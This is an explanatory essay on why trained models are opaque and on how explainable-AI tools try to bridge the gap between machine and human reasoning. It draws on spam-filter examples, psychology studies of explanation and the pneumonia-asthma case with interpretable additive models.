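# The gap between machine and human reasoning, and the tools meant to explain opaque models

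## Why a model can be open to view and still not be understood

A computer model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A model can be opaque even when anyone can read its code and inspect every number in it. Many of the systems that sort images, score borrowers and write text are opaque in this sense. Their makers can often show that the answers are good without being able to explain how the model reached a particular one. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists themselves find it hard to say why an AI application responds to an input as it does.

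The field of explainable artificial intelligence builds tools for this problem, which describe a trained model's behaviour or inner workings in terms a person can use. The field has grown recently, but Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace it to at least the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, early programs that worked from hand-written rules.

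### How a trained model works

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as an email or a photograph in numerical form, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability. The properties of the input that it uses are called features, such as a word in an email, an edge in a photograph or a patient's age. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity in the calculation affects the next.

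A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, feed the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

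A training program sets the model's weights, starting from arbitrary values and a large set of examples whose right answers are known. It runs some examples through the model, measures the error, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process, often millions of times. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure is not mysterious, since students in a first course often program it themselves. However, nobody can survey the trained network it produces.

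*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learned. They know every step of the training procedure, but they could not have predicted from it what the weights would encode.

### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque, and later writers still start from that division. First, a company or a state may hide the system on purpose. Second, reading code takes specialist skills that many people lack. Third, these systems calculate in ways that don't match how people think. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on AI in medicine, quotes Burrell's description of this mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

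It matters whether a model is opaque because of secrecy, missing skill, or a mismatch between machine and human reasoning, because the remedies differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this point from Burrell and applies it to AI governance. Disclosure cures secrecy, and training or expert help makes up for missing skill. Neither does much about the mismatch, the subject here, which remains even when an expert can see the whole model. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that people met secrecy and the need for expertise long before machine learning, in any institution that withheld its reasons or wrote them in jargon.

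### A spam filter worked by hand

Burrell's example is a spam filter faced with the well-known email in which a stranger abroad offers a share of a fortune. A person recognises a type of story: there is a swindler, there is bait, and a request for bank details will follow. The filter has a list of words with weights, among them "please", "money" and "contact". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list is this short:

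| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| please | 0.4 |
| contact | 0.6 |
| urgent | 0.9 |
| money | 1.1 |
| meeting | −1.5 |

The score of a message is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅, where each w is the weight of a word and each x is 1 if that word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Any message that scores above 2 goes to the spam folder. "Urgent: please contact me about the money" scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.1 = 3.0, so it goes to spam.

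So far the filter and the person agree, but nothing in the filter's sum corresponds to the idea of a scam. A daughter stranded abroad who writes "Urgent, please contact the bank, I have no money" also scores 3.0. A swindler who writes of an "inheritance" and a "discreet partner" scores 0 and gets through, as does one who uses all four suspicious words but adds "meeting", for a total of 1.5.

The weights have no deeper rationale either. If the daughter's message appears in training labelled "legitimate", the procedure might lower the weight of each of its four listed words by 0.05, which reduces the message's score to 2.8. The weight for "meeting" doesn't change, because the word isn't in the message. The weight of 1.1 for "money" is the result of thousands of such small adjustments.

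*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, which tests an early learned filter on spam mixed with messages from a mailing list for linguists, notes that a message is spam because it was blindly mass-mailed, whatever its content. But spam has distinctive language, so a filter can identify it by that language without representing how it was sent.

### Why handwritten digits are harder

The spam filter can be checked by hand, but Burrell's other example, a network that recognises handwritten digits, is much harder to check. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network takes in pixel values, hidden layers extract features, and the output layer gives the digit. A small version might take images of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs, and have one layer of 30 hidden units and ten outputs. It would have 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 weights,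 while large language models have billions.

The weights are hard to interpret as well as numerous. A person explains why a figure is a 7 by mentioning the bar across the top and the slanting stroke, but Burrell's illustration of the weights inside such a network shows patterns that match no familiar category such as curves, bars or diagonals. A reader can at least guess why "money" has a weight of 1.1, but not why the weight between a pixel near the left edge and the twelfth hidden unit is 0.7. A pixel's effect also varies between images. Because each unit replaces negative sums with zero, the same dark pixel can push the output towards "4" in one image and away from it in another, depending on the rest of the image.

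### Four difficulties under one word

The two examples contain at least four separate difficulties, although people speak of a single "gap" between machine and human reasoning. A tool that helps with one difficulty may not help with the others.

The most obvious reason is size. Extending the spam filter to 50,000 words wouldn't change the arithmetic, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. They note that people cannot visualise a relationship among more than three variables. A good summary would help, but it would leave things out.

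A model can be open to view and still be hard to understand because its features are unfamiliar. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes how networks build their own features, called embeddings, which may represent quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field. Using fewer of these features would not make them easier to understand. The problem does not affect all models equally, though. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas noted that the methods common in decisions like lending mostly used features that experts had chosen by hand, such as length of employment.

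A model can also be hard to understand because its procedure differs from a person's. It might judge a letter by adding up scores for five ordinary words, and although the words are few and familiar, no one judges a letter that way. Such differences tend to show up as errors that no person would make. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites image classifiers that mislabeled pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice.

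The lack of a stated reason is the easiest difficulty to overlook, because it can remain even when someone fully understands the rule. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. The rule would be short, and anyone could apply it without knowing why fruit should have anything to do with shoes. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive, which they distinguish from inscrutable. A model's weights record that an association held in the training data, but even an exact description of the weights does not justify the rule.

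### Interpretable models, and explanations after the fact

There are two broad ways to respond. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The other is to leave the opaque model as it is and produce a post-hoc explanation, which is a description, made after training, of a model that wasn't designed to be followed.

"Simple enough to follow" can mean different things, and Lipton's paper is the standard attempt to distinguish them. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The five-word spam filter meets both definitions. A filter with 50,000 words is still decomposable, because each weight belongs to a word, but no one could simulate the whole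 model. The digit network is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

Lipton adds algorithmic transparency, which concerns training. For a linear model such as the spam filter, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. No comparable guarantee existed for deep networks when the paper appeared. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories to sort the models it compares, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them.

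No type of model is inherently interpretable. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a model with readable parts can be misinterpreted. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity, so someone who looked only at the weight for vaccination could draw exactly the wrong conclusion.

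A different worry is that post-hoc explanations can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the case of the daughter's message, "The filter blocked this email because it resembles a known type of fraud" is plausible but doesn't describe what the filter did. The faithful explanation is "Four words added up to 3.0, and the limit is 2", which most people won't see as a reason. Sokol and Flach warn that post-hoc tools that work on any model, and are popular for that reason, can yield explanations that lack truthfulness about the underlying model. Lipton left open how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not "merely appeasing".

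Lipton notes that people have none of these forms of transparency. The reasons they give for their decisions are also post-hoc explanations, and seem unlikely to describe how the brain made those decisions.

### The argument for explanation tools, and Kroll's objection

The usual case for explanation tools is that people cannot follow machines because machines reason differently, and that tools can narrow this difference and produce explanations that satisfy those who need them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that secrecy may be hard to solve, but that decision systems that can explain themselves can address both people's lack of skill and the mismatch with human reasoning. The US defence research agency DARPA built a programme on similar hopes. According to Sokol and Flach, it aimed to produce models that are easier to explain and still predict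 well, and to enable people to understand, trust and manage them.

A model that is open to view can be too large for a reader to understand even when its procedure is entirely familiar, so the difference between machine and human reasoning is not always why a model is hard to understand. A tool meant to explain the model can also satisfy people with a plausible explanation without narrowing that difference.

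*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose. Outsiders can ask what the requirements were, which alternatives the builders rejected, and how well the outputs hold up in practice. If nobody can answer, Kroll argues, it is because the builders chose to leave those questions unanswerable, perhaps out of laziness. Kroll calls deploying an inadequate system malpractice and does not accept complexity as an excuse, since aviation systems are complex and still come with robust safety guarantees. Kroll also doubts that explanations are a remedy, because a system can attach one to a wrong answer as readily as to a right one, and people already inclined to believe a machine may then believe it more.

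Much of this is persuasive, especially the point about responsibility, but the mismatch remains. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, but replies that understanding them is often unnecessary. That may well be right for a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model is sound, but an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused a loan learns little from design documents. The objection does show that we should check in every case whether the builders needed an opaque model. Some researchers would allow only interpretable models where the stakes are high.

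Opacity also depends on who is looking. Sokol and Flach treat it as a spectrum that shifts with the background knowledge of the audience, so an explanation that serves an engineer may be useless to a patient. What makes an explanation satisfactory has a literature of its own, but the argument for the tools can only be tested on particular models, with four questions:

1. What did the model do?
2. How would a person have reasoned about the same input?
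3. What tool did people use to connect the two?
4. Was the resulting explanation good enough, and for whom?

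## What makes an explanation satisfactory

People who build explanation tools have often relied on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objects to this and turns to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, where researchers have long studied how people explain things to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four findings about everyday explanations, which answer why a particular thing happened.

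### Four findings about everyday explanations

The spam filter can illustrate all four. Suppose the daughter stranded abroad wrote yesterday, "Urgent, please contact the bank". That message scored 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.9, just under the limit of 2, so it arrived. Today she sent it again with "I have no money" added, which raised the score to 3.0, and the filter blocked it. Her mother finds the message in the spam folder and asks why it was blocked.

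Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened instead of Q, where Q is what they expected. The mother expected today's message to arrive as yesterday's did, so the answer she wants is the word "money". *Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, notes that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because one only has to understand the difference between two cases.

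Explanations are also selective. A full account of the blocked message would include all four words, their weights, the limit, and the thousands of small adjustments that produced each weight. People don't expect all of that. They pick one or two causes, and Miller warns that cognitive biases influence the choice. "Money" has a weight of only 1.1 and could not have blocked the message by itself, but it looks like the cause because the other three words were already there yesterday.

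The third finding is that people prefer causes to statistics. Even if it were true that 95 per cent of messages with a score of 3.0 are spam (an invented figure), telling the mother so wouldn't make her feel that she knew why. According to Miller, a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless its cause is also explained. Here the cause is that swindlers want money and therefore write about it. This is a problem for explanation tools, because a tool that gives this cause is no longer describing the filter.

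Finally, explanations are social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to know. An engineer may want to hear that the weight for "money" is too high. The mother may believe that somebody at the email company read the message. If so, she first needs to hear that the filter adds up scores for words.

Some philosophers doubt that all causal explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) mentions David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks that traditional theories can deal with contrastive explanations. The dispute makes little difference to a tool, which can answer contrastive questions whether or not every question is contrastive.

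Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers in the field say "contrastive" when they mean "counterfactual". A contrastive explanation cites an actual difference, such as that today's message contains "money" and yesterday's did not. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. Leaving out "money" would have changed the output, but so would adding "meeting", which lowers the score to 1.5. Only leaving out "money" relates to how today's message differs from yesterday's.

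The method Mittelstadt and colleagues describe for finding counterfactuals includes a choice between such alternatives. A program searches for an altered input c that minimises λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x), where x is the actual input, f is the model and T is the desired output. The first term penalises outputs that differ from T, and λ sets how heavily. The second term, d, measures how far c is from x, so whoever defines d decides whether the mother is told about "money" or "meeting".

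### Feeling satisfied and understanding

Miller's findings describe what people look for in an explanation, but people can feel satisfied without having understood anything. Psychologists have several ways to distinguish satisfaction from understanding.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to use it first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the psychologists called "placebic". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

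| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

In Langer and colleagues' experiment, an empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours, but did nothing for large ones. Popular accounts usually leave out the large favours and report that any "because" will do. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) criticises these accounts. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 50 per cent with the empty one and 62.5 per cent with the real one. The gap between no reason and an empty one is then 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be noise. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes's partial replication,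 did not reproduce the original result. It found that people cared which reason they heard, and that "because I feel really sick" worked better than "because I don't want to wait". Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that became famous. Moreover, the experiment measured whether people stepped aside, which they may do without finding the reason satisfactory.

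Later experiments with AI systems are better evidence here. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions. An online calculator supplied the right answers. During ten practice problems, one group saw no explanations, and another saw empty ones, such as that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run. A third group saw informative ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later because the monthly payments will be higher. Everyone then did ten test problems without help.

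People who saw informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who saw empty explanations and 2.87 for those who saw none. The difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically clear, but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer who only asked users whether they liked the explanations would not have found out which ones worked.

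The advantage of informative explanations over none was clear in the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but not quite clear in their average error. Empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that any explanation will satisfy people. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, about a calculator whose rules they knew, which is easier than explaining an opaque model.

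Other studies that Shymanski and colleagues summarise had mixed results. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. Nourani and colleagues used heatmaps over images and found that meaningful and meaningless explanations led to different levels of confidence. Empty explanations may be easier to spot in a heatmap because people can see that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

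Language models can now turn the output of explanation tools into fluent prose, which raises the same worry. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave such texts to two language models standing in for human readers and collected 2,730 judgments about forecasts of a household's electricity use. The texts raised the models' confidence without making them more accurate, and a control with placebo text suggested that the mere presence of text was responsible. But in the first of the five experiments, adding the prose to the figures it described raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could be chance. No people took part, so the result bears mainly on settings where one model reviews another's work.

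People also misjudge their understanding when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants, sixteen Yale graduate students in the first study, then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, whereas people's ratings of their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots fell much less or not at all. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People seem to mistake being familiar with a device and able to picture its parts for understanding how it works.

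Shymanski and colleagues report that Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with AI explanations. People who had seen explanations of individual decisions overrated their understanding of the system, then lowered their ratings after a test. This suggests that an easy way to check any explanation tool is to ask users to predict what the model will do before asking how well they understand it.

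Simplicity can also make an explanation more satisfying than it should be. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo described an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. Without further information, nearly everyone preferred the single disease. Lombrozo then told people how common the diseases were. To use invented numbers, if 1 alien in 100 has the disease that causes both symptoms, and 1 in 5 has each of the others, independently, then the chance of having both common diseases is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, four times the chance of having the rare one. People took such figures into account, but needed disproportionately strong evidence before they gave up the simpler explanation. When the figures made it clear which explanation was more likely, the preference for simplicity could disappear.

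People may find an explanation of a model more satisfying if it cites one feature than if it cites four, even if all four affected the model's output. However, Páez cites an experiment with 390 participants that casts doubt on whether simplicity determines if people accept a set of logical rules as an explanation.

### Model, understanding or justification

If satisfaction is a poor guide, the standard has to come from what an explanation is for, and here philosophers disagree.

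Mittelstadt and colleagues compare most explanation tools to scientific models. Many tools replace a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly for inputs close to the case being explained. Newton's physics is a similar simplification, which works well for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Such an explanation is useful to people who know where it stops working but can mislead others.

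An example from Miller shows how a simplification fails. Suppose you believe a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you hear it has three wings, you will probably assume it lost one. If you hear it has two, you may decide it is a fly, and you will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. The effect of wings on your judgment depends on the size of the change and on the legs, so a tool that gives each feature a single weight must get some of these cases wrong.

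For people subject to a decision, Mittelstadt and colleagues favour counterfactual statements, which a program can compute exactly. Páez, by contrast, defends simplified models. In the philosophy of science an explanation normally has to be true, and Páez argues that no explanation of a particular decision by an opaque model can meet that condition, but understanding is less demanding. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions, yet passengers understand the network better with it than with an accurate survey. Which map is suitable depends on the user's background knowledge, expertise and available time.

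Páez wants understanding to be objective, so an explanation must do more than give a particular person a sense of understanding. The person must be able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand the warming if they can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures.

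The spam filter shows how the two positions differ. A mother who learns that her daughter's message would have arrived without "money" knows something exact and useful, and her daughter can resend it without that word. But the mother can't tell whether "Urgent, please contact Dad about the money" would get through. With the table of weights, she could add up "urgent", "please", "contact" and "money", the only weighted words in it, and get 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.1 = 3.0 again. A single counterfactual is enough to fix one decision, but Páez is right that understanding the filter takes more. Both sides agree that users must know the limits of a simplified model, and Páez quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues on this point.

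Páez's argument that true explanations are out of reach is less convincing. It rests partly on the randomness in how these networks learn, but once training is over the weights are fixed and anyone with access can trace the calculation. A true account of the decision therefore exists, but it is far too long to understand.

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* starts from the explanations people ask of each other. When a council bans tall buildings, it states that it believes the ban is necessary to protect recreational facilities, and the public can judge whether that is a good reason without scanning the councillors' brains. Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to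 assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli claims only that something in machines can play the same part in our predictions as beliefs do, not that machines literally have beliefs.

On this view, an explanation is often good enough to assess a decision if it takes the form of reasons and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. It need not be complete, or even faithful. Zerilli imagines a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and has in effect learned to give a high rating to anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low rating. Real tools may be almost as predictable. Zerilli cites a finding that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the ratings of an American tool that used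 137 variables.

The weakness of this position is that an explanation can predict well and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a tool rates prisoners by their ethnicity, and a rule based on age happens to give the same rating in nine cases out of ten. An explanation that cites age is brief, sounds like a reason and predicts most ratings correctly, but it conceals the one fact a prisoner would need in order to object. In Zerilli's example, knowing that a tool linked a person's Hispanic heritage to criminality would be enough to contest the rating's legality, but the explanation reveals this only if it names the factor the tool really used. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that an explanation may attribute a decision to a more acceptable feature that stands in for a legally protected one.

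Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations, but treats them as exceptions. Yet deeper explanations seem to be usually needed when a decision affects someone's rights, because the person rarely knows in advance whether the stated reason is the real one.

### The double standard

Zerilli responds to this demand for faithfulness by arguing that we don't make it of people. The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who guessed at the causes of such behaviour tended to give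 the same reasons as the people themselves. They concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.

Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

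If human reasons are this unreliable and we accept them anyway, it seems unfair to ask more of machines that do the same jobs. Zerilli adds that brains and neural networks are opaque in the same way, since both work through many simultaneous processes that cannot easily be summarized.

One reply is that this evidence is sound but leaves out what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who tells an applicant that the problem was a lack of experience has also made a commitment. If she hires somebody equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make future decisions fit the reason she gave. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Follow-up studies of switched choices fit this idea. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended. In another experiment, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues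 misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and the resulting change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially in those who had argued for it.

People who give a reason normally commit themselves to acting on it, but a typical explanation tool has no such effect on the model it describes. If the tool cites age when the model relies on ethnicity, its explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. People may also trust the tool's reasons too much, because they assume the commitment that normally comes with a human reason.

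The reply shows that the two kinds of opacity differ, but it does little for the applicant the recruiter has already rejected. The recruiter's later consistency doesn't make her account of that decision true. The reply also doesn't show that human reasons are better predictors overall than explanations of models, since nobody had measured them against each other when it appeared. Finally, it assumes that the explanation comes from outside the model. The contrast is less sharp for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because it computes the answer partly from that text.

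A simpler reason to ask for more faithful explanations from machines than from people is that we can get them. We can routinely have a model judge the same applicant a thousand times with one detail changed and no memory of earlier rounds, which is impossible with a recruiter. A higher standard of faithfulness is unfair only if it is equally hard to meet in both cases.

### Whether the two kinds of thought can be compared

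Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, argues that human and machine reasoning share no common measure, whereas the double-standard debate assumes that they can be compared. A person recognises a handwritten zero because it looks like an upright oval, while a network relies on patterns of pixels that no programmer could have specified. Fazi calls these two ways of forming concepts incommensurable, a term that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied to rival scientific theories. Fazi argues that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, and that people and computers have none. If so, opening the black box with an explanation tool might only reveal "that there is nothing to translate".

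The strong form of this claim can be tested. Researchers might find a quantity inside a digit-recognition network that rises whenever a figure contains a closed loop, and show that altering this quantity changes the network's answer as a person would expect. People might also learn a feature that a network had discovered on its own and apply it correctly to new cases. Either result would count against the claim, because it would show a concept that people and networks can both use without shared experience.

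Fazi could reply that such successes are interpretation, not translation. Following Kuhn, Fazi grants that a term with no equivalent in another language can still be made intelligible, and that some comparison of human and machine thought is unavoidable, even if it remains partial. But this weakens Fazi's claim considerably. If the claim only means that networks use features we don't yet have words for, it is plausible, and explanation tools can still succeed by giving us new ones. If no successful explanation could count against the claim, it gives no reason to expect the tools to fail.

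### Five criteria

None of these positions provides a single standard, because an explanation can serve one purpose well and another badly. Five criteria, which do not include whether people like an explanation, cover the purposes that matter here.

1. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model's actual route to the output. To check this, one changes what the explanation cites and sees whether the output changes accordingly.
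2. It is intelligible if its intended audience can follow it with the knowledge and time they have.
3. It is contrastive if it answers the question the person had in mind, about why the model gave this output and not the one they expected.
4. It is useful for prediction if it enables people to say what the model will do with new inputs, including inputs on which it will fail. Whether they then make better decisions is a further question, which takes experiments to answer.
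5. It is usable for challenge if a person affected by a decision can find in it a wrong fact or an unacceptable reason and object to it, as European law gives people some right to do.

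## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions trained computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Their most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided these were too risky to use on patients. A simpler model, trained on the same kind of data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts this work and revisits the old data with a model that doctors can read and edit.

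### The data and the task

The project was meant to help doctors decide which patients to admit. Those at high risk would go to hospital, and those at low risk would take antibiotics at home, which is cheaper and reduces their exposure to infections that spread in hospitals.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. Each record held 46 features, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30 per cent of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent died. One of the models was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features, much as the spam filter does.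 Its results were so close to those of the other models that telling it apart from any one of them would have taken about 450,000 cases on average.

The networks' advantage looked larger on a second set of 2,287 patients, where the task was to predict death, intensive care or a severe complication. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports 0.863 for the best network and 0.774 for logistic regression.

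This gap, which Caruana and colleagues cite as evidence of what the project gave up, is an unreliable measure of that loss. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients and did worse when trained on all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. A set of if-then rules scored 0.851, and a simple Bayesian model, which in effect adds up a separate contribution for each finding, scored 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network.

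### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk came from a program that learned if-then rules. It was true of the data, though a doctor would expect asthma to raise the risk, because asthma already makes breathing difficult and pneumonia makes it harder. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

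Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 in 100 asthma patients die when they get intensive care, 20 in 100 would die if sent home, and 11 in 100 patients die overall. The model learns the 6% death rate and rates asthma patients as lower risk than average. It estimates P(death | asthma, usual hospital care), but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs P(death | asthma, sent home). If the doctor follows the model and sends asthma patients home, those patients lose the care that kept their death rate low in the data.

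None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so no model could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care. More data of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. Their database held only patients who had been in hospital. They noted that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital care, which would be unethical.

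The doctor knows why asthma patients did well and can work out what would happen if that reason went away. The model has learned only that asthma is associated with good outcomes, not what causes them, so it cannot be used to predict that change.

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a model that used the asthma rule would rank the test patients' risk more accurately than one that didn't. It would also be more dangerous to use in patient care.

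The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the rule too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to rate them as safe to send home. The team therefore went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

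### One curve for each feature

Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. A generalised additive model replaces the weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a starting value that reflects the average risk. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two features together, which people can view as a heat map. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains that this design uses curves because they can take any shape, which makes the model more accurate than a linear one, while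 still letting a reader look at one feature at a time.

The training program first fits a curve for each feature. It then searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors and keeps the most useful ones. The pneumonia data had 46 features and 1,035 possible pairs. The program kept 10 pairs, so the model had 56 terms.

Each curve plots a feature's contribution to the log-odds against the feature's value. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, reaches zero at around 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. It jumps slightly at 67, which Caruana and colleagues think might reflect retirement and the accompanying changes in health insurance.

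Here is one invented patient, aged 75, who has asthma and takes 36 breaths a minute. The contributions are also invented, and all other terms are zero.

| Term | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Breathing rate | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
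| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | −2.1 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Risk of death, 1/(1 + e^(−total)) | 10.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% |

If the hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 12 per cent, it will send this patient home if it uses the unedited model, but admit them if it uses either edited version.

The model was no less accurate for being readable. On the 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues measured these values:

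| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

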